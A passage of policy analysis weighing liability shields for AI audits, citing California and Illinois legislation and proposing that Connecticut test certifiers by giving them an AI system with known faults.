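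In the illustration, a compulsory audit without a shield does best whether the auditor is good or weak. The remaining argument for a shield is political, since a legislature that will not require audits may be able to encourage developers to have them by offering a shield. California's recent history gives this some support. The Assembly committee's analysis lists several AI bills whose earlier versions required audits, and none had become law with the requirement intact.

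In Illinois, however, a bill that requires audits and offers no shield passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, perhaps partly because its fines are low and it holds them largely to their own standards. Their support therefore does not show that they would accept a stricter law without a shield.

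Connecticut's pilot could provide evidence on whether companies shop for lenient certifiers. The state could send each approved organization the same AI system with known faults and count how many each one finds. If companies then mostly chose the organization that found the fewest, the critics would have a strong case for ending the protection.
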